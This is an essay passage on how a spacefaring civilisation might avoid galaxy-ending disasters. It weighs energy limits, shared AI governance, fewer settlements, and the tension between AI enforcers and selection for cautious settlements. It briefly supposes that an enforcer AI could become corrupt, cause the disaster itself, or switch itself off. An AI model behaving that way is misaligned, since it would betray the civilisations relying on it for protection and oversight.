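In a 2026 essay, Jordan Stone returned to the problem of disasters that could end a galactic civilisation. Stone now puts the chance that such disasters are possible at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day". The danger comes from actors being powerful, different from one another and numerous, so Stone looks for ways to remove one of these features. Stone warns that any plan made now is very likely to be bad, and considers AI alignment more useful to work on.

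The first way is to limit power by allowing each civilisation less energy and material than it would need to cause a disaster. An enforcer with larger resources could police the limit, or neighbours could agree to act together against anyone who exceeded it. Stone objects that an enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself, and that an agreement among billions of civilisations would fail wherever a few of them pooled their resources.

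A limit on energy might also fail to prevent vacuum decay, the worst danger. Stone assumes that triggering it would take at least the energy of a star, but in Strumia's simplified simulation a tiny fraction of that was enough when concentrated in extremely energetic electrons. Inspectors would therefore do better to look for enormous accelerators than to monitor total energy use.

Stone thinks divergence would be the easiest feature to change. People could send the same AI to every system and update it from a central location, though a fault at the centre could then reach them all. Settlements might also agree without enforcement, if advanced civilisations tend to discover the same moral truths. They would only have to agree not to risk destroying everyone, but the agreement would have to be almost universal. If one settlement in a million dissented, a galaxy with 100 billion of them would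 have 100,000 dissenters.

Limiting the number of actors is the most direct approach. Stone rejects staying in the solar system or a few nearby systems because it would give up most of what humanity could achieve. In Ord's model, this option looks better for survival than Stone's dismissal suggests, since the safest number of settlements was below twenty in every case tried earlier. If aliens exist, however, humanity doesn't control the number of dangerous actors.

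People could also spread widely without creating more dangerous actors by founding the low-capability settlements that Ord suggested. These would have simple technology, virtual inhabitants or no people at all. But settlements with simple technology would depend on others for defence, and the machines running a virtual world would have all the power its inhabitants lacked. If those machines could build and launch things, they would need the same guarantees as Forethought's enforcers.

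### Enforcement against selection

Selection for prudence works only if settlements are free to differ and to fail. Enforcement makes them alike in at least some respects and prevents some of their failures. In principle, enforcement could handle disasters that spread between settlements, and selection could handle those that stay local. Forethought's AI would stop only disasters that reach other settlements, so it would not stop a settlement from breeding a deadly virus in isolation, even if the virus killed everyone there. Selection can't help with the worst disasters that spread, because if everybody dies, no careful survivors are left to take over.

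Rules against racing could even help selection favor cautious settlements. In the site model, reckless settlements can resist displacement only because they found daughter settlements so quickly. If an enforcer cut their founding rate from 0.20 to 0.14 per decade, a cautious minority could displace them at any level of spill.

This division of work probably wouldn't last, though. An AI that watched every large laboratory would often see a local disaster coming, and people would ask it to intervene. Forethought's version allows voters to add prohibitions, so they could require it to intervene. Each added prohibition would save lives but also reduce the penalty for recklessness.

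If enforcers in the site model prevented three-quarters of the disasters that reckless settlements bring on themselves, those settlements' death rate would fall from 5 to 2 percent per decade. Reckless settlements would then need 10 percent of sites (0.02/0.20) to be empty to replace their losses. Cautious settlements need the same share, so caution would no longer be an advantage. If enforcers prevented more than three-quarters of these disasters, reckless settlements would displace cautious ones.

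That would be worthwhile as long as the enforcers worked, because selection operates by killing whole settlements. But selection couldn't correct the enforcers. A settlement with a better enforcer could replace its neighbours only if it were free to design that enforcer, and the proposal forbids any probe to leave without an approved copy. If the enforcers did switch themselves off after the galaxies lost contact, the settlements left behind would have relied on them for billions of years, and most might be descended from reckless ones.
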